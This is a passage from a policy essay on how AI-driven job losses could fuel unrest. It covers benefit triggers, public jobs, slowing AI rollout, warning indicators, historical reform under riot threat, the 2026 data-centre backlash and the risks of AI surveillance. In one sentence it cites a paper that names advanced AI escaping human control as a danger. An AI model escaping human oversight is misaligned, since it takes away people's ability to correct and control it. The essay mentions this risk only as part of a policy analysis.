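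Announcing any scheme can raise hopes, and people respond to announcements before they feel the effects. In France, protests concentrated in the weeks after the prime minister, Alain Juppé, presented his austerity plan to parliament on 15 November 1995. Italians protested in October and November 1994 against cuts planned for the following year. Both plans threatened losses, and hopes of gains may spread more slowly, but a government that announces a citizens' dividend should expect people to start counting on it.

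Governments could make fewer announcements and put more support into law. Automatic triggers would commit them to pay if unemployment passes a certain level, without anyone having to promise prosperity. Anthropic wants extended unemployment benefits to start automatically in every state, because the current triggers can take effect late and Congress has repeatedly had to pass emergency extensions.

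A trigger only helps if the payment arrives. During the pandemic, American states took months to set up emergency extensions and made billions of dollars of improper payments, partly because of old computer systems. Replacing those systems would do more to prevent broken promises than adding another scheme. Only 52% of the world's population has any social protection, according to the same framework, so many governments would have to build payment systems almost from scratch.

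People notice services they use every day more easily than a change in tax credits. Dynan and colleagues suggest free or cheap nursery education, public transport or care for older people, which would go to everyone and so carry less stigma than benefits for the poor.

Governments can give honest forecasts, including how uncertain they are, at almost no expense. The experiments on political statements found that optimistic politicians can make voters less interested in protection, which can leave the country less prepared if the forecast proves wrong.

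### Plans and laws in 2026

AI companies published much of the year's most ambitious advice. The Next Web's *OpenAI calls for robot taxes, a public wealth fund* (2026) describes an April document in which OpenAI proposed both of those measures, along with a four-day week, dividends for citizens and a safety net that expands automatically. Altman called the proposals a starting point. Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A 'Social Contract' For The Intelligence Age* explains that the fund would give every citizen a stake, including people with no investments. By August OpenAI had awarded grants to 14 independent projects, according to *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026).

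Anthropic's framework, from June, has three levels. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* summarises them.

| Unemployment | Main proposals |
|---|---|
| About 5% | investment accounts for more people, wage insurance, training grants, tax credits for firms that keep and retrain staff |
| About 10% | longer unemployment benefits, help for the worst-hit industries, basic-needs payments, perhaps a slower rollout of AI |
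| Unprecedented | new taxes, and possibly basic income, a public fund or shared ownership |

The company also committed $350 million, with $200 million for research and trials of such policies and $150 million for early-career fellowships. It is least sure about the top level, where the sums would be largest and AI companies would have the most to pay.

Google DeepMind economists have compared the options in two papers, both titled *Economic Policy for AGI*. Jacobs and Imas (2026) evaluate eleven policies by how well they protect people's welfare, how much power they give citizens, how feasible they are and whether they would still work if AI developed differently from expected. The other paper uses an automated, multi-agent method to assess 24 measures, and recommends starting with a negative income tax and targeted industrial policy as the strategy governments would be least likely to regret.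 Neither comparison is a substitute for trying a policy on real people.

*Global Economic and Financial Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, an IMF note published in April that came out of a December 2025 workshop, argues that governments should treat AI as a transition affecting whole economies, not as an ordinary new technology. On its AI page, the IMF warns that young people and middle-income workers may come under the greatest pressure without large investments in education and retraining. It wants poorer countries to expand digital infrastructure as well as skills.

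Much less of this has become law. The United States has created investment accounts that the government seeds at a child's birth, but they can hold only index funds, not stakes in individual AI companies. Anthropic wants to extend them to young adults and exposed workers. Even accounts opened at birth build wealth slowly, since $1,000 growing at 7% a year becomes about $3,400 after 18 years. TAA has lapsed, so workers who lost their jobs after 30 June 2022 cannot claim from it. Dynan and colleagues note that large tax cuts in 2017 and 2025, and benefit cuts in 2025, worked against redistribution.

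So the United States has mostly moved away from what these plans recommend, and company proposals may not change this. *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* argues that social contracts usually come from affected people forcing concessions out of the powerful, and that a company can't hand one down to a public that hasn't decided what it wants. A company's plan could still help campaigners, who can quote it when the company lobbies against a tax.

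### Money without work

Transfers may also fail because people want more than money from a job. Dynan and colleagues report a survey that asked 12,000 Americans to imagine robots doing almost every job better and more cheaply. Two thirds thought this would be mostly bad, because people need jobs for purpose and dignity, and 21% thought it would be mostly good. When asked how people should get an income in that world, 39% chose a guaranteed public job and 31% a monthly payment.

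In an experiment in a refugee camp, Hussam and co-authors found that work improved people's psychological wellbeing more than cash alone did. Two thirds of those employed were willing to keep working for a while without pay.

Governments could respond by creating public jobs. Dynan and colleagues think caring for children and older people would suit such a programme best, because many families will want this care and be unable to afford it, and some of the work needs little training. Road building, a common choice for public jobs in the 1930s, now depends much more on skilled workers and machines.

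Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb found that long-term unemployed Germans became much more satisfied with life when they retired, while people retiring from jobs felt about the same as before. Most of the unemployed people had gained neither work nor colleagues, and the researchers think they felt better because nobody expects a pensioner to have a job. A translator who loses her profession at 35 has no equally respectable way to be out of work. Attitudes might change if millions of people were in her position, but that could take longer than the job losses did.

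Until that happens, a generous payment may protect people from poverty without easing their resentment. It might then do more to prevent riots over rent than to win back voters who feel the country doesn't need them.

### Slowing the rollout

A government could also reduce the shock itself. Anthropic says it would support rules and incentives to manage the pace of job losses if unemployment reached about 10%. The rules would have to cover every firm, because a firm that slowed down alone would lose business to its competitors.

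A slower transition requires fewer layoffs because some workers retire or change careers anyway. Suppose an occupation has a million workers, 5% of whom leave each year, and employers will eventually need 40% fewer staff. Over ten years, employers could make that cut by not replacing people who leave. Over two years, they would have to lay off about 300,000 people.

Slowing the transition would spare experienced workers real losses but disappoint younger workers' expectations, unless firms also had to keep some entry-level jobs open. If firms shrink an occupation by not replacing the people who leave, they hire no beginners, and they already appear to be hiring fewer.

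The main objection to slowing AI is that it would delay the benefits AI could bring. In Dynan and colleagues' mildest scenario, AI makes the American economy about 5% bigger after a decade, so a year's delay would cost roughly 0.5% of national income, or $150 billion in an economy of $30 trillion. Paying 3 million displaced workers $30,000 each would cost less, at $90 billion. If growth came anywhere near Amodei's 10% a year, delay would cost far more than $150 billion.

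That comparison assumes that governments would pay the $30,000. *GAGI* (2026) cites work by Korinek and Stiglitz arguing that, for everyone to gain, redistribution has to be in place before displacement passes a certain threshold. On this view, a country has little need to slow down if its benefits system already works. Other countries may need time to build one, but the delay helps much less if the government does nothing with it.

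### What a planner could track

Anthropic would use the unemployment rate as its main trigger, and also watch wages, underemployment, labour force participation and the labour share. These measure what has happened to people, but not what they expected or whether they think the outcome is fair, so a planner relying on them could easily miss two of the three routes to discontent.

| What to track | What it could reveal |
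|---|---|
| Pay after tax, rent and energy bills, by age and occupation | Real losses that average income hides |
| Displaced workers' new pay compared with their old pay | Whether the safety net is working |
| Graduates who find a first job in the field they trained for | Missed expectations among the young |
| Income people expected a year ago, and the income they think they deserve, compared with what they got | The size of the expectation gap |
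| Whether people think their group gets a fair share of the gains from AI | Group relative deprivation |
| Whether people think that voting or complaining works | Whether a grievance is likely to stay peaceful |

In *Governing AI's Creative Destruction*, Ozturk (2026) suggests a simple benchmark for the first two: a decent standard of living that people can depend on through job changes and into retirement.

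Measuring the expectation gap requires asking the same people every year what they earn and what they expect to earn the next year. Someone who earned 100, expected 108 and got 103 is about 5% short of expectations, and so is someone who earned 100, expected 100 again and got 95. Only the second person's income fell, so unemployment or wage insurance would help only that person.

The samples have to be much larger than those in the 1960s surveys of Black Americans. A margin of error of 2 percentage points requires about 2,400 people from each group.

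*GAGI* proposes adjusting national income per head for inequality. The economist Amartya Sen suggested multiplying average income by one minus the Gini coefficient, measured from 0 to 1. If average income rises from 100 to 105 while the Gini coefficient rises from 0.40 to 0.43, the adjusted figure falls from 60 to 59.9. The index can show that gains are spreading badly, but not whether people mind.

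Even good indicators would give many false alarms, because serious unrest is rare. Suppose it breaks out in 25 of every 1,000 country-years, and a warning sign appears before 80% of those outbreaks but also in 10% of calm years. Planners would see about 118 warnings, and only 20 of them would be followed by unrest. Responding to the other 98 would waste little if planners paid unemployment benefits on time, but a great deal if they sent in the police.

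## What would unrest do to the governing of advanced AI?

If transition policy fails, unrest would hit governments while they were still working out how to control AI. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes three dangers from advanced AI: states could use it to dominate rivals, terrorists could use it to make biological weapons or attack infrastructure, and it could escape human control. The paper recommends that governments track the most powerful AI chips, protect the best models from theft and deter one another from reckless projects.

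To govern advanced AI, a state needs regulators who understand the technology, rules that outlast a change of government, the power to make companies comply, and agreements with its rivals. Unrest could damage all four, although public pressure can also push a government to act.

### Regulators, rules and money

An AI regulator has to recruit people who could earn far more at the companies they inspect, and keep them for years. Ministers would have little time for that during a wave of riots. They might also divert money from testing AI models, since few voters would notice.

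AI rules can be revoked even in calm times. In October 2023 President Biden used a Korean War law on defence production to order companies training the largest models to share their safety test results with the government. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025. A leader who responds to unrest with emergency decrees can also act quickly, but the next leader can easily undo them. If unrest brings down several governments in a row, such rules may never last long enough for companies to take them seriously.

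Protesters can also defeat a rule directly. In November 2018 France's "yellow vest" movement began blocking roads over a planned rise in fuel tax, meant partly to cut carbon emissions. The government dropped the rise within three weeks. Drivers would have paid the tax at once, while the benefit to the climate would have come slowly and gone to everyone. AI safety rules have a similar weakness, because people notice when a rule delays a useful product but not when it prevents an accident.

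Relying on tax revenue from AI could make a government reluctant to enforce its own rules. Suppose it raises $100 billion a year in taxes on AI companies and pays all of it to displaced workers. Its regulator then discovers that the newest models, which bring in half of that revenue, can help people make a biological weapon. Switching them off for six months would cost the government $25 billion. It would have to borrow the money, cut the payments or leave the models running. Large spending cuts in Europe have tended to come with more unrest, so a government that fears unrest might well leave the models running. It could reduce the temptation by building up a reserve in good years.

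### Agreements with rivals

An agreement to limit AI is worth little if the other side expects the next government to abandon it. In the United States, a treaty needs a two-thirds vote in the Senate, which is hard to achieve even when politics is calm. A leader who needs growth to keep social peace would also hesitate to accept limits that a rival might secretly ignore. Foreign inspectors could make the leader look weak at home, and an insecure government may not want outsiders to see how it uses AI against its own citizens.

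Unrest could also cause dangerous misunderstandings between governments. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the great powers to restrain each other by threatening to sabotage any AI project that aims at dominance. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. It can keep the peace only if each government knows who attacked what. If local saboteurs cut the power to a large data centre during a crisis, the government might blame a foreign state and retaliate.

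Peaceful protest can have the opposite effect. In 1982 around a million people gathered in New York to demand a freeze on nuclear weapons, and in 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy their intermediate-range missiles. People still argue about how much protests like this contributed, but the marches at least gave American politicians reason to think that voters would reward an agreement.

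### When participation outruns institutions

Samuel Huntington, who compiled the list of Olson's nine reasons, thought disorder was most likely when people entered politics faster than a state could build institutions to deal with them. Huntington (1968), in *Political Order in Changing Societies*, used this to explain the coups, riots and insurgencies of the 1950s and 1960s in Asia, Africa and Latin America. He set out the argument as three ratios:

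**social frustration = social mobilisation ÷ economic development**

**political participation = social frustration ÷ mobility opportunities**

**political instability = political participation ÷ political institutionalisation**

In social mobilisation, schools, cities and mass media draw people out of traditional life and lead them to want more. Economic development makes it possible to satisfy those wants. Mobility opportunities are chances to get ahead, for example by moving to a city or getting a better job, and people who lack them turn to politics instead. Institutionalisation is how stable and valued parties, legislatures and other public bodies have become.

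Suppose each quantity starts at 1. If social mobilisation doubles while the economy grows by half, frustration rises to 1.33. If opportunities to get ahead then shrink by a fifth, participation reaches 1.67. If institutions don't change, instability also rises to 1.67. Institutions would have to become two thirds stronger to keep instability at 1. Huntington gave these quantities no units, so this example only illustrates how the parts of his argument fit together.

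Economic growth reduces frustration in the first ratio, so fast growth from AI should reduce unrest. Huntington found some support for this in rich countries. Across 53 countries in the 1950s, faster growth went with less domestic violence (a correlation of −0.43), but among 34 poorer countries there was almost no relationship (−0.07). AI could still cause unrest through the second ratio, because a graduate who can't find a first job has lost a chance to get ahead and might put her energy into politics instead.

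Huntington's best figures come from a study of frustration in 62 countries, which compared what people had come to want with how far their societies could satisfy it. Of the 36 countries with a large gap, only two were very stable, whereas six of the 26 with a small gap were very unstable. These figures do not show whether weak institutions turned frustration into disorder.

Tilly objected that Huntington's argument was close to circular. Huntington wrote that the regimes that fell to great revolutions had shown little capacity to bring new groups into politics. Tilly asked how anyone could have known beforehand that they had less of this capacity than the many similar regimes that survived. He also complained that most of the evidence compared different countries at one moment, though the theory was about change within a country. In a Michigan State University thesis, Kelley looked for the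 predicted pattern in 27 European societies and did not find it. More repressive governments also had more instability, although they may have become repressive in response to it.

Someone applying the idea to AI can avoid the circularity by measuring institutions before anything goes wrong. They can check now whether a regulator has enough skilled staff, whether a job applicant rejected by software can appeal, and whether a council can refuse a data centre. Most American towns coped with the campaigns of 2026 because residents already had such channels, but people who object to how a company trains its next model have none.

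### Reform under threat

Pressure from below can also lead to better institutions, such as the wider vote that Acemoglu and Robinson think elites granted to prevent revolution. Their model also shows when payments alone might be enough. If payments made only in dangerous years bring as much in those years as the vote brings every year, the model implies that

**value of temporary payments ÷ value of the vote = 1 − β × (1 − q)**

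Here q is the chance that a revolution will be possible in any given year, and β is how much people care about next year compared with this one. If β is 0.9, temporary payments are worth 19% as much as the vote when revolution is possible in one year out of ten, and 82% as much when it is possible in eight years out of ten. So people are more likely to win the vote when the threat of revolution is rare, and may get only payments when it is frequent. Acemoglu and Robinson suggest that this may explain why Germany, which had the most developed socialist party in the nineteenth century, introduced a welfare state.

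If Carvalho is right that AI will gradually take away workers' power to threaten anybody, payments they win now could stop later. While they still have leverage, workers who expect that have good reason to demand something harder to withdraw, such as shares in AI companies or a say in how regulators work.

Britain's Great Reform Act of 1832 is the best-studied test of whether the threat of unrest leads to reform. Before the act, at most 3% of English people could vote, and most of the growing industrial cities had no member of parliament (MP) of their own. The agricultural riots in the name of Captain Swing mostly took place between the general elections of 1830 and 1831. The 1831 election was in effect a referendum on reform, which the Whigs and Radicals supported and most Tories opposed.

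Aidt and Franck (2015), in *Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution*, mapped 2,818 riots and counted those within 10 kilometres of each of England's 244 constituencies. The reformers' average share of seats rose from 42.9% to 56.6% between the two elections, and each extra riot nearby was associated with a rise of 0.47 percentage points. On this estimate, the riots alone would have raised the average share to about 48%. Aidt and Franck describe that rise as about half of the actual increase, but their figures imply nearer two fifths.

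The riots might simply have happened in places that already favoured reform, so the researchers ran several checks.

- The number of riots near a constituency did not predict its result in 1830, before most of them had happened.
- Riots 50 to 75 kilometres away made no clear difference, so voters seem to have reacted to what they saw near home.
- The unrest spread along the roads from Kent, so Aidt and Franck also used each constituency's travelling time from Sevenoaks, where they place the first riots, to predict how many it would have.

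Estimates based on travelling time, or on comparing similar constituencies with and without riots, were two to five times larger than the simple estimate. An effect that large could account for the whole increase.

MPs seem to have been less frightened by the riots than local voters were, perhaps because most MPs did not live in their constituencies. In March 1831, before the second election, the reform bill survived a crucial vote in the House of Commons by 302 to 301. In *What Motivates an Oligarchic Elite to Democratize?*, Aidt and Franck found that rural riots had no clear influence on how MPs voted. Violence in towns had some influence, but petitions and peaceful meetings mattered more. Aidt and Franck estimate that the bill would have failed without these pressures, though some MPs supported it because they expected to benefit from it.

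Fear of the riots therefore probably helped bring about reform, but the rioters got little from it. The Act roughly doubled the electorate, to between 4% and 6% of the population, but farm labourers still could not vote. The Whig government that passed it had also used troops against the rioters, with the quiet support of the Tories. Frightened governments might treat people who lose out to AI similarly, for example by protecting well-organised professionals and using the police against everyone else.

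The pattern may extend beyond Britain. Aidt, Leon and colleagues report in *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation* that credible threats of revolution also led to pre-emptive democratic reform elsewhere in Europe and in Africa.

But extending the vote is simpler than regulating AI competently. The Whig leaders had favoured parliamentary reform for years, so they knew what they wanted to do when the opportunity came. A frightened government with no plan for regulating AI is likely to adopt whatever the protesters are asking for.

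### What the backlash of 2026 has changed

American campaigners have asked mainly for limits on data centres, and most of what they have won has been limits. In *Data Center Discontent Drives State Legislation Surge*, Bernard (2026) tracked 473 bills in state legislatures in 2026 for an environmental justice group, which has an interest in the outcome. Only about 11% offered new or larger incentives to build data centres, compared with 32% of the bills he had reviewed a year earlier. By the end of July, 47 measures had passed.

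| What the measures did | Number |
|---|---|
| Imposed new regulations on data centres | 16 |
| Collected data or commissioned a study | 12 |
| Reduced existing incentives | 9 |
| Increased incentives (both passed in April 2025) | 2 |

The remaining measures did other things. None of the 47 was a federal law. Maine's legislature passed a moratorium, but the governor vetoed it.

New York then became the first state to impose a statewide pause on large new data centers. The one-year pause covers sites that draw 50 megawatts or more, roughly the average demand of 40,000 American homes (Stanciuc, 2026, *New York freezes new data centres for a year*). The state will use the time to write rules protecting the environment and the energy grid (Associated Press, 2026, *New York won't build big data centers for a year*).

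Several of the ideas in these bills look sensible and respond to real losses that residents complain about. Some would limit secret agreements between developers and officials, and others would make developers set money aside to clean up abandoned sites or supply some of their own power. But they do very little about biological weapons or loss of control, because a dangerous model is no safer if a company trains it in another state. Turner Lee and West also argue in *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* that pauses on building don't remove the need to hold companies accountable.

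Bernard notes that many activists dislike AI itself, yet that objection almost never appears in state bills. He counted only bills about data centres, so he would have missed AI laws that don't mention them. The best-known of these, which California passed in September 2025 before most of the campaigns began, requires the largest AI developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents.

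A bill in Congress from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez would halt new AI data centres until the country had comprehensive AI safety laws and broad protections for workers. If such a bill passed, anger about electricity and jobs would have produced rules on dangerous AI, much as anger about farm wages helped to bring about parliamentary reform. The bill hadn't passed by August, and Congress could instead override the rules that states have made. Politics and Rights Review's *How AI Backlash Became Electoral Politics* (2026) describes a contest between state regulation and this kind of federal preemption.

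Data centre laws might still help future regulators by accident. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to know where the most advanced chips are, and a state that requires large sites to report their electricity use would know roughly where to look.

### Who gets to decide

A few companies decide what powerful AI systems can do, and a small number of officials decide how much to interfere. In the 2025 Pew report that found so few Americans hopeful about AI, about six in ten also had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use it responsibly, and a similar share lacked confidence in the government to regulate it effectively. Yet nearly three times as many people worried that the government would regulate too little as worried that it would go too far.

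In Pew's 25-country survey the same year, a median of 55% trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively, but only 37% trusted the United States and 27% trusted China. So an agreement that only those two countries could enforce might struggle to win public support elsewhere. These surveys measure whether people expect institutions to do a good job. Legitimacy also depends on whether people think those institutions have the right to decide, and someone might accept the authority of a clumsy regulator but reject that of a highly capable company.

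Citizens' assemblies, which bring together a roughly representative group of people to study a question and recommend an answer, could give the public more say. Irish politicians had avoided the question of abortion for decades when a citizens' assembly recommended liberalising the country's strict law in 2017. The next year, 66% of voters agreed in a referendum to remove the constitutional ban.

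France's experience was less successful. After the yellow vest protests, President Macron set up a climate convention of 150 randomly chosen citizens and promised to pass on their proposals "without filter". They made 149, but the government dropped or weakened many of them. The members rated its response at little more than three out of ten. An assembly can therefore create an expectation gap of its own, because its members do months of work expecting someone to act on it.

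A few experiments have consulted the public on AI. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot. Anthropic trained a model on the results, and it showed less social bias than a comparable model trained on the company's own principles, with similar abilities. But the company still decided how to use the findings. In Taiwan in 2024, about 450 people took part in an online assembly on fraud, including advertisements that used AI to fake celebrities. They favoured making online platforms responsible for the advertisements they carry, and the legislature passed a similar law within months. The government had already wanted to act, so the assembly may mostly have shown legislators that the public would support them.

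None of these examples tested whether participation prevents unrest. Ireland and Taiwan also had legislatures that could carry out the recommendations. If an assembly in a small country asked for slower AI development, its government could do little to slow a company based in California.

### Surveillance and repression

A government that fears unrest may decide to watch its citizens more closely instead of giving them a larger say. According to Tilly, Huntington thought modernisation would bring political decay unless governments moderated or restricted its impact on people's political involvement. An insecure ruler could easily treat that as permission to keep the public out of politics. Hendrycks and colleagues list political stability among the aims of a good AI strategy, and want governments to combat the disruptive effects of automation. They also warn that AI surveillance could make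 a totalitarian regime "unshakable", which a ruler who cared only about stability might see as an advantage.

Officials often use new powers for purposes nobody mentioned at the start. France declared a state of emergency after the terrorist attacks of November 2015, and within weeks police had used it to put more than 20 climate activists under house arrest before a UN conference in Paris. AI would make such powers much easier to use on a large scale, since software can read far more messages and recognise far more faces than police officers can.

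Repression would also weaken the regulation of AI. Police who relied on a company's software to identify protesters would have a reason to oppose any rule that might force the company to withdraw it. Employees who knew about a dangerous model would hesitate to contact a journalist or a regulator if they suspected the government was reading their messages. Independent experts might move abroad.

Police should find out who fired at an Indianapolis councillor's house in April 2026, but that doesn't require a list of everyone who spoke against a data centre at a council meeting. Legislators could ban police from using AI to identify people at lawful protests, require a judge's approval for targeted surveillance, and make emergency powers expire after a few months. Expiry dates alone are weak protection, though. The French parliament extended its state of emergency six times, then wrote several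 of the powers into ordinary law.
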